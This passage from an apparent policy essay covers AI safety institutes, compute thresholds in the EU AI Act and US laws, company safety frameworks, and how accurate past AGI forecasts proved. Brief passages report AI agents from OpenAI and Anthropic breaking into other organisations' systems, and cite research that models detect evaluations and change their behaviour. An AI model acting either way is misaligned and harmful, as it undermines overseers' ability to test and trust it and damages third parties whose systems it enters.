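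Japan opened its institute in February 2024, inside an agency that promotes information technology, to work on evaluation methods and guidance. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the network's purpose as sharing resources and running joint evaluations, and reports that Britain leads or co-leads many of its activities.

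A year earlier, no government had such an institute. The speed with which they spread suggests that governments were copying one another more than making ten separate judgements about when AGI would arrive. Once Britain and the United States were exchanging test methods, any other government that wanted to join in needed a similar body, whatever its ministers thought of the forecasts. This fits how van Lente and Konrad describe collective expectations.

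| Body | Start | Where its founders placed it | Could it demand access to a model when it opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Science and technology department | No |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | Commerce Department | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information technology agency | No |
| European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | No, but it gained the power in August 2026 |

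The European AI Office is different because it enforces a law, the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures after a member of the European Parliament asked her whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules. The question followed news about the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

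On 31 July 2026 the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. That brought the total to about 180, if nobody had left in the meantime. The Commission would have needed more staff that summer whatever happened, because the Act had set the date for enforcement to begin, 2 August 2026, two years earlier. The headline, however, suggests a reaction to events, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

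### Paris and the new names

The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told participants that nobody would win the AI future by "handwringing about safety". The final statement gave priority to making innovation thrive. About 60 countries and international bodies signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

Opinio Juris treats Britain's refusal to sign the statement as part of a turn away from safety to match American priorities. The government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. MacCarthy wanted governments to stop discussing extinction and thought the statement sidelined the subject, so he was disappointed that Britain had not signed. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that ministers had stopped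 worrying about danger, since the text said little about it. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a new American administration, which would fit either reading.

Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias.

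MacCarthy is partly right that the new name matched what the institute had always done. Its staff had tested for weapons and hacking from the start, but the founding paper also listed loss of control among its four priorities, and the government kept that one. A ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country should not ignore them. Ministers had kept the most speculative priority and dropped one of the most immediate, the reverse of what Marsh had asked for.

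The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In December the international network also removed "safety" from its name.

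### Why the institutes survived

The American institute stayed open in 2025, which suggests that the institutes did not depend entirely on politicians' fear of catastrophe. One reason it survived is that a government can use the same testers for different purposes. Someone who can measure whether a model helps to make a biological weapon is useful both to a minister who worries about extinction and to one who worries only about terrorists or China. In its institute's 2023 founding paper, the British government had also given a reason that did not depend on who was in office, which was that only governments could run certain tests because these require very sensitive knowledge.

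The staff and the access would also have been hard to replace. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the British institute has lasted through Conservative and Labour governments, and that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos. Anthropic also offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but evidently not as early. The Commission had no power to require access until August 2026. Britain had no such power either, but it got access first because Anthropic trusted its testers.

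Cavanaugh and Singer see this as leverage for a middle-sized country. They also credit the institute with an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people. That is probably too generous, since many of the industry's firms check ordinary commercial software and would exist without the institute. Still, having an industry around it gives the institute more defenders than a taskforce with one researcher would have.

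Both institutes had to give something up to survive. The British institute dropped its work on bias, but its purpose hardly changed. In 2024 its staff said they equipped governments with an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. The renamed AI Security Institute says it equips them with a "scientific understanding" of the risks. The American body kept its testers but lost its original justification, because its mandate is limited to demonstrable risks and leaves little room to prepare for capabilities that nobody has yet shown.

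The institutes may still need the forecasts. Politicians changed their tone in February 2025, but forecasters did not withdraw their warnings, and a month later Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI within about two years. The institutes have therefore shown that they can survive a loss of political favour, but nobody knows whether they would survive several years in which AI stopped improving. The American committee on recombinant DNA survived after the danger it was created to address had faded, but only because gene therapy gave it new work.

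### The four tests applied to Britain

Britain easily meets the citation test, because Sunak, Donelan and the founding paper all referred to what future AI might do. But they rarely relied on a particular forecast, and the most specific date came from Clifford in a television interview.

The government announced the taskforce nine days before the pause letter and committed £100 million to it a month before Sunak met the three executives. The letter therefore cannot explain the taskforce's creation, and the meeting cannot explain its creation or its funding. Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting and eight days after the statement on extinction, so either could have influenced that decision.

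The evidence on design is the strongest. In about six months, a taskforce meant mainly to promote AI became a body that tested its dangers. In April it was supposed to build up British AI and spread its use safely. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that only the safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute in November. The work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in the department.

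Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analyses the role of ideas in policy and reaches a similar conclusion, that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. That talk is difficult to separate from ChatGPT, the product that set it off. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, studies the summit as one of the first international initiatives on generative AI, which people were already using. Without ChatGPT, the warnings might have had no more effect than the sentence in the 2021 strategy.

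Without the forecasts, Britain would almost certainly still have had a taskforce, and Sunak would still have wanted a prominent international role for the country after Brexit. He could have found one in a summit on AI and medicine, for example. But it is much less likely that a taskforce on adopting AI would have hired people to check whether models can deceive their operators.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's older AI body, offers a rough comparison. Founded in 2018, it worked mainly on problems such as bias in existing systems. It lost its independent advisory board in September 2023, the same month the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its own board, with Bengio as a member. The government may have let the older board go for administrative reasons, and a comparison of only two bodies is weak evidence. Drafts of the taskforce's terms of reference from May and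 June 2023 would be more informative, because they could show whether officials had begun to change its job before the executives came to Downing Street.

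## Rules that have forecasts built into them

Legislators who impose duties on AI developers have to decide which models the duties cover. That decision is partly a forecast, because the models that worry legislators most do not exist yet. The British government, by contrast, could open a testing institute without predicting anything in particular.

### Compute thresholds

Several governments use a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on a chip. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, so its provider must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers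 to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold in state law.

Each threshold is a forecast that dangerous abilities will appear at about that scale and seldom much below it. EU legislators were fairly open about this in an explanatory note to the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. They called compute "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities, described the number as an "initial threshold", and wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of risk. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, already exceeded the European threshold when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The American threshold was a bolder forecast, because no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the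 order.

Compute has a major advantage over any test of ability because developers know the figure in advance, as they reserve chips long before training ends. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, a provider must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, which can be before there is a finished model to test.

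Biden's order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the reporting line in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. Training runs rarely get much more than 40% of a cluster's full speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials would have known which companies could cross the line before any of them did.

### How the numbers age

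A fixed number covers more models every year. If the compute behind the largest model grows by a factor g each year, then

years until crossing = log(threshold / largest model today) / log g.

The American threshold was five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If the training compute of the largest model had grown fivefold a year from then, it would have reached the threshold in March 2024, five months after Biden signed the order. At fourfold growth, it would have taken about 14 months. By March 2026, fivefold annual growth would put the largest model at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times the European threshold.

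The crossing seems to have come somewhat later than this. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that two publicly available models were above 10²⁶ in April 2025 and about 30 were above 10²⁵. Epoch AI, the research group whose database they used, had counted more than 30 at GPT-4's scale by June. One model had crossed 10²⁵ in March 2023, but by mid-2025 doing so was no longer exceptional.

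Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models regulators would have to deal with by the end of 2028. They first projected that the total computing power for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This was an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They then assumed that 30 to 40% of the total would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

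The number of models that EU officials supervise will differ from these totals, because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe, and companies that modify somebody else's model may acquire duties of their own. The totals also depend on a weighting that Kumar and Manning acknowledge is a judgement. But even the bottom of the range is more than three times the April 2025 count.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety say they assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warn that the threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models". One provider can have many models, so 165 models would not mean 165 providers, but the AI Office would still have far more risk assessments to read than the experts had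 planned for.

Regulators could avoid this growth with a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, a model covered in 2025 might fall outside the rule if it came out in 2028, although it could do just as much harm.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold has to rise as the largest models grow. California's law is about catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A threshold for catastrophic risk should fall, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed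 for a dangerous ability dropped to a third each year, an ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would require 10²⁵ after about two years and one month.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

When legislators chose these thresholds, developers improved their models mostly by training them with more compute. They now also get better results by using more compute when a trained model answers a question, a stage known as inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match it by making repeated attempts and reasoning for longer. That model would fall below both thresholds, and none of the threshold regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on inference compute.

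There is also some doubt about which training counts. Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that Biden's order left it unclear whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted towards the total, while in the EU it probably does. California's law counts compute used for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a small one, which may then be more capable than its own compute suggests.

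Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking that a company has reported its compute accurately or disclosed all the relevant training runs. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could try to split its training into several runs and report each one separately.

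### Who can change the number

| Rule | Threshold | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission amends it by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The commerce secretary could update it, until Trump revoked the order |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature amends the law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
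| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The legislature amends the law; a new state office can write rules to implement it |

The European Commission has a statutory duty to update the European threshold when necessary, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. It would do so by delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes the aim as continuing "to single out the most advanced models". The version of the law in force on 27 July 2026, on the Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Act contains no formula for updating it automatically, so the Commission has to decide that the old forecast has failed and propose a new one.

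The Commission can also correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has a similar impact. The exact threshold therefore matters less than it appears to, provided that officials find the small, capable models in time.

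Drafts of the American laws show legislators losing confidence in compute as the only test. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a $100 million cost test, and a new state body would have set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As computing became cheaper, more models would have passed a fixed compute threshold, but the cost test would have excluded some of them. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million and the price of computing then halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered.

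New York's legislators also began with a compute test and a $100 million cost test, but they replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The final version takes effect in January 2027. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't predict how dangerous their models are, so a small company with a very dangerous model would have only the lighter duties.

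### Promises that depend on a capability

Developers' own safety policies contain conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies along these lines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes capability thresholds as points at which an ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". METR found such thresholds in nine companies' policies.

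Most of them follow much the same procedure. The company names a harm, such as a biological attack, and an ability that would make it much easier. It tests each new model for that ability, often at several points during development. If the model has it, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft of its weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

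Such a system removes only some of the need for forecasts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that its tests "act as tripwires rather than forecasts", because nobody needs to predict when a model will reach the threshold. But the company still has to predict which abilities will be dangerous and which safeguards will be enough. It also needs a rough date, since safeguards take time to build. The deadlines for replacing encryption exist because of the same difficulty.

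OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each type of risk, High and Critical. According to Future AGI's *Frontier Model Safety Analysis 2026* (2026), a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

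OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Two days after the declaration, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The commitment therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released the model but did not stop the release, since the framework allows release if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems that July, so the framework may not be the only reason for these changes.

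The case also shows why a tripwire needs a forecast. Safeguards at the Critical level are supposed to protect the public while a model is still in development, but OpenAI announced the model's Critical rating two days before the release began. A company can have these safeguards in place on time only if it expects the model to reach that level. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in less than seven months, which left little time to build new safeguards.

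### A promise rewritten

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*All the labs AI safety plans*, 2025). The policy sorted models into levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. That month Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

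On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The change greatly weakens the promise. The old policy required a pause whenever a model had a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, while the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic is also well ahead of its rivals. If every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time, because two companies cannot both be well ahead of each other. None would have to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. The condition also makes the pause depend on an estimate of what rivals have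 built, which is harder to check than a test of Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic's position has some merit, because the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one does not. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 also shows that it will sometimes pause without the pledge. But a ministry can plan around a promise more easily than around a company's goodwill, and a voluntary promise is a poor substitute for a rule if the company can rewrite it as soon as keeping it hurts its business.

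State law would not have prevented Anthropic from rewriting its policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework in which they define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis found that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The law, which took effect less than eight weeks before Anthropic changed its policy, lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains it. New York requires the same frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

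Outside graders have found most of these policies weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against the standards of other high-risk industries, and the median company got 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, five months after the rewrite in which the company dropped its clearest promise.

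### The duty to forecast

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further and makes forecasting part of compliance. Signatories must define tiers of systemic risk by model capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. For each systemic risk, they must also provide "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

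A company whose best model is at the second tier for cyberattacks would have to estimate when it will have a model at the third. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, for example a 10% chance by June and a 50% chance by the following March. It must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys, combined forecasts or estimates made with other providers. METR's sample framework for companies, last updated in August 2025, has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

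Other parts of the code also depend on predictions. Signatories must:

- try to collect information for their timelines after a model goes on sale;
- review their frameworks in the light of how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months;
- describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, and how its successors may differ;
- leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment.

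The company must take measures before it goes ahead if a risk is unacceptable, or is "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". This means a company can be obliged to act on its own forecast while its present model is still safe enough.

This gives companies a reason to predict late dates, because an early date means they must adopt expensive safeguards sooner. They also have a reason to give investors early dates. The AI Office can compare the dates in companies' frameworks with those they give investors, since signatories give it unredacted access to the frameworks within five business days of confirming them. When Congress created the defence committee on AGI, it gave officials a similar job, but they have no comparable right to see each developer's forecasts.

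The AI Office needs staff who can judge the estimates. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting complained in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted a foresight unit with a strong technical record. Without such a unit, the Office could collect every developer's timeline but learn little from them.

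### Acting early on a developer's measurements

People can agree on a rule with a trigger even if they disagree about when the trigger will be met. An official who expects AI to make cyberattacks much easier in 2027 and one who expects this in 2040 can both accept a duty that begins when tests show AI has this ability. If the second official is right, the rule imposes little burden in the meantime. The duty can also apply before anyone has suffered harm.

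Compute thresholds have only part of this advantage. They take effect when a training run is large enough, whether or not the model is dangerous, so developers must do the paperwork even if sceptics about the danger turn out to be right. They are also hard for a developer to dispute, because they depend only on the size of the run. A threshold based on capability follows the danger more closely but is easier to dispute. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can itself block action. They also note that developers' published thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model crosses one.

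The company that runs the tests usually loses money if the tests find a problem. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates the models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Honest testers can also miss an ability if they don't try hard enough to bring it out. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when somebody is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so even full access does not guarantee a sound result.

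It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which companies must test their models, to use the test results to decide what safeguards they need, and to have someone outside the company check both. The EU comes closest to this arrangement. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials who evaluate a model can demand all the access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights, and can require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. If they have initial evidence of an infringement and the risk of serious damage is urgent, they can keep a model off the market.

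When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate models, it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may count against some of the most experienced testers, because developers are their main clients. Although the Commission's evaluators can check what a model does today, they must wait until the estimated date has passed to check a developer's estimate of when its next model will reach a higher tier.

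## How accurate the forecasts have been, and the public bodies that assess them

Several groups have checked forecasts of AI test results, revenues and events for dates that have now passed. Some forecasts were too bold and others too cautious, often in the same set of predictions. Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030.

### Predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares how fast each quantity grew with how fast the scenario predicted it would grow. A score of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65.

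The score can be turned into a new date. The scenario came out in April 2025, and in it AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The end of 2027 was then 2.75 years away. At 65% of the predicted pace, the wait would be

2.75 / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years,

which gives mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this it put the whole transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

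The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75% and their median is 84%. The graders considered computing power less informative than what the models can do, so they averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 58% would put superintelligence at the end of 2029 and a score of 84% in mid-2028, so the averaging method alone can shift the date by about a year and a half.

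The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the graders thought the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

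Some of the scores reflect mistakes in the forecast's starting point more than its view of the future. The length of coding task that models can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error. The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly, mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, as one of the writers explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts.

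The forecasters graded their own predictions, which gave them a reason to be generous. But they also published their spreadsheet and gave themselves a mediocre mark, which makes the assessment more credible. A greater weakness is that one year's pace may not last. If everything in the scenario sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR later found at Anthropic, progress would go from 65% to about 124% of the predicted pace. One company's figure cannot be applied that broadly, but the calculation shows how quickly a forecast that looks too early can come to look reasonable.

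Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses a larger set of forecasts, from 421 people who took an online survey around the start of 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
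| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

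The underestimate of revenue is the most striking error, since the respondents were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents doubled or tripled the figure they were given. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

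The forecast error on SWE-bench may be partly due to flaws in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI reported finding faulty marking in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, out of 500 in the test. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so scores much above 84% would have been hard to reach legitimately. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

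The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Here the score is

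[(1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.65)² + (1 − 0.30)²] / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have had by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody's skill. Still, the worst miss was on weapons of mass destruction, where a government would most have wanted a good forecast. There was a fourth question, about persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework and nobody could score it. A forecast about a company's own ratings is partly a forecast of what the company will decide to publish.

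Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better over one year, but the difference was too small to show which timeline was more credible.

### Longer records, and three executives' claims

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute checked the early results in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July of that year, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups had also expected lower AI scores on several benchmarks. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so general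 caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known individual record. In a 2021 blog post he described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten judges the post almost entirely right. The exceptions it lists include two events that came earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had predicted 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The reviewer co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the assessment needs an independent check, and the post is specific enough for anyone to do one.

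In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few people who assess forecasts do.

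The median date Metaculus users gave for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours gave it as 2031 in March 2025, and by early 2026 it was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. The expected wait therefore grew from six years to seven in roughly a year. The question is still open, so this doesn't show that the earlier date was wrong. But if forecasters use all the available evidence, nobody should be able to guess which way they will revise next. The earlier fall of almost 40 years in five suggests that they had been slow to take in the evidence, unless they were very unlucky.

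Chief executives' forecasts rarely include both a date and a measurable outcome, but three can be checked, at least roughly.

- In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make the comparison difficult.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its own products and systems in May 2026, 14 months later. Amodei had been speaking about programming in general, not about one of the companies most committed to automating it.
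- In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for a biological attack. By the end of 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their safeguards or ratings because they could not rule out serious help to non-experts. His timing looks good, although the companies acted as a precaution, and whether a model can really supply all the steps remains uncertain.

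Musk's forecast about general ability and Amodei's about programming were too early, but Amodei was about right on the narrower danger his company had spent months studying. Three forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since people tend to remember an executive's worst predictions. Still, it would make sense for officials to give more weight to a forecast about one tested ability than to one about intelligence in general.

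### Why a survey's wording matters so much

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It randomly divided the 2,778 respondents to its 2023 survey. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median answer was 2116.

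These answers are very hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time employers need to adopt the machines, but the questionnaire's instructions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The 69-year gap seems to come mainly from the wording, since researchers may picture a benchmark when they read "task" and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation".

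Respondents to earlier surveys also expected machines to master all tasks long before all occupations. In 2016 they expected the first in about 45 years and the second in about 120. In 2022 the medians were 2060 and 2164. The form of the question also matters, since asking in which year the chance will reach 50% tends to produce earlier dates than asking how likely the milestone is by a given year.

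So a minister should not quote 2047 as the date that experts expect. The change between surveys is better evidence than either date, because the questions were worded the same way in both years. From 2022 to 2023, the median date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Both groups had become more confident in rapid progress, though their median dates were still decades apart.

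In the latest large survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

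We can't tell from the 2023 and 2026 forecasts whether experts came to expect AGI sooner or later. Experts in 2026 gave a date for AGI three years later than the one experts gave in 2023, but the institute asked different people about a different milestone and added a condition. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A median can hide deep disagreement among experts. In the panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

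### What the RAND review recommends

Sarma and colleagues, whose review for RAND is the fullest recent assessment of AGI forecasting, conclude that the field is immature. Forecasters have no track record on AGI because it has not arrived. They can show skill on short-term questions with clear answers, but that skill may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. An older analysis of 95 predictions about human-level AI found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

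The models behind many timelines have also had little outside scrutiny. One of the most influential, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, uses certain assumptions to estimate when developers will have enough computing power to match the human brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by factors of ten or more, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues found thoughtful criticism of such models but no systematic attempt by independent teams to reproduce them, look for coding errors or test other assumptions, as climate scientists routinely do with their own models.

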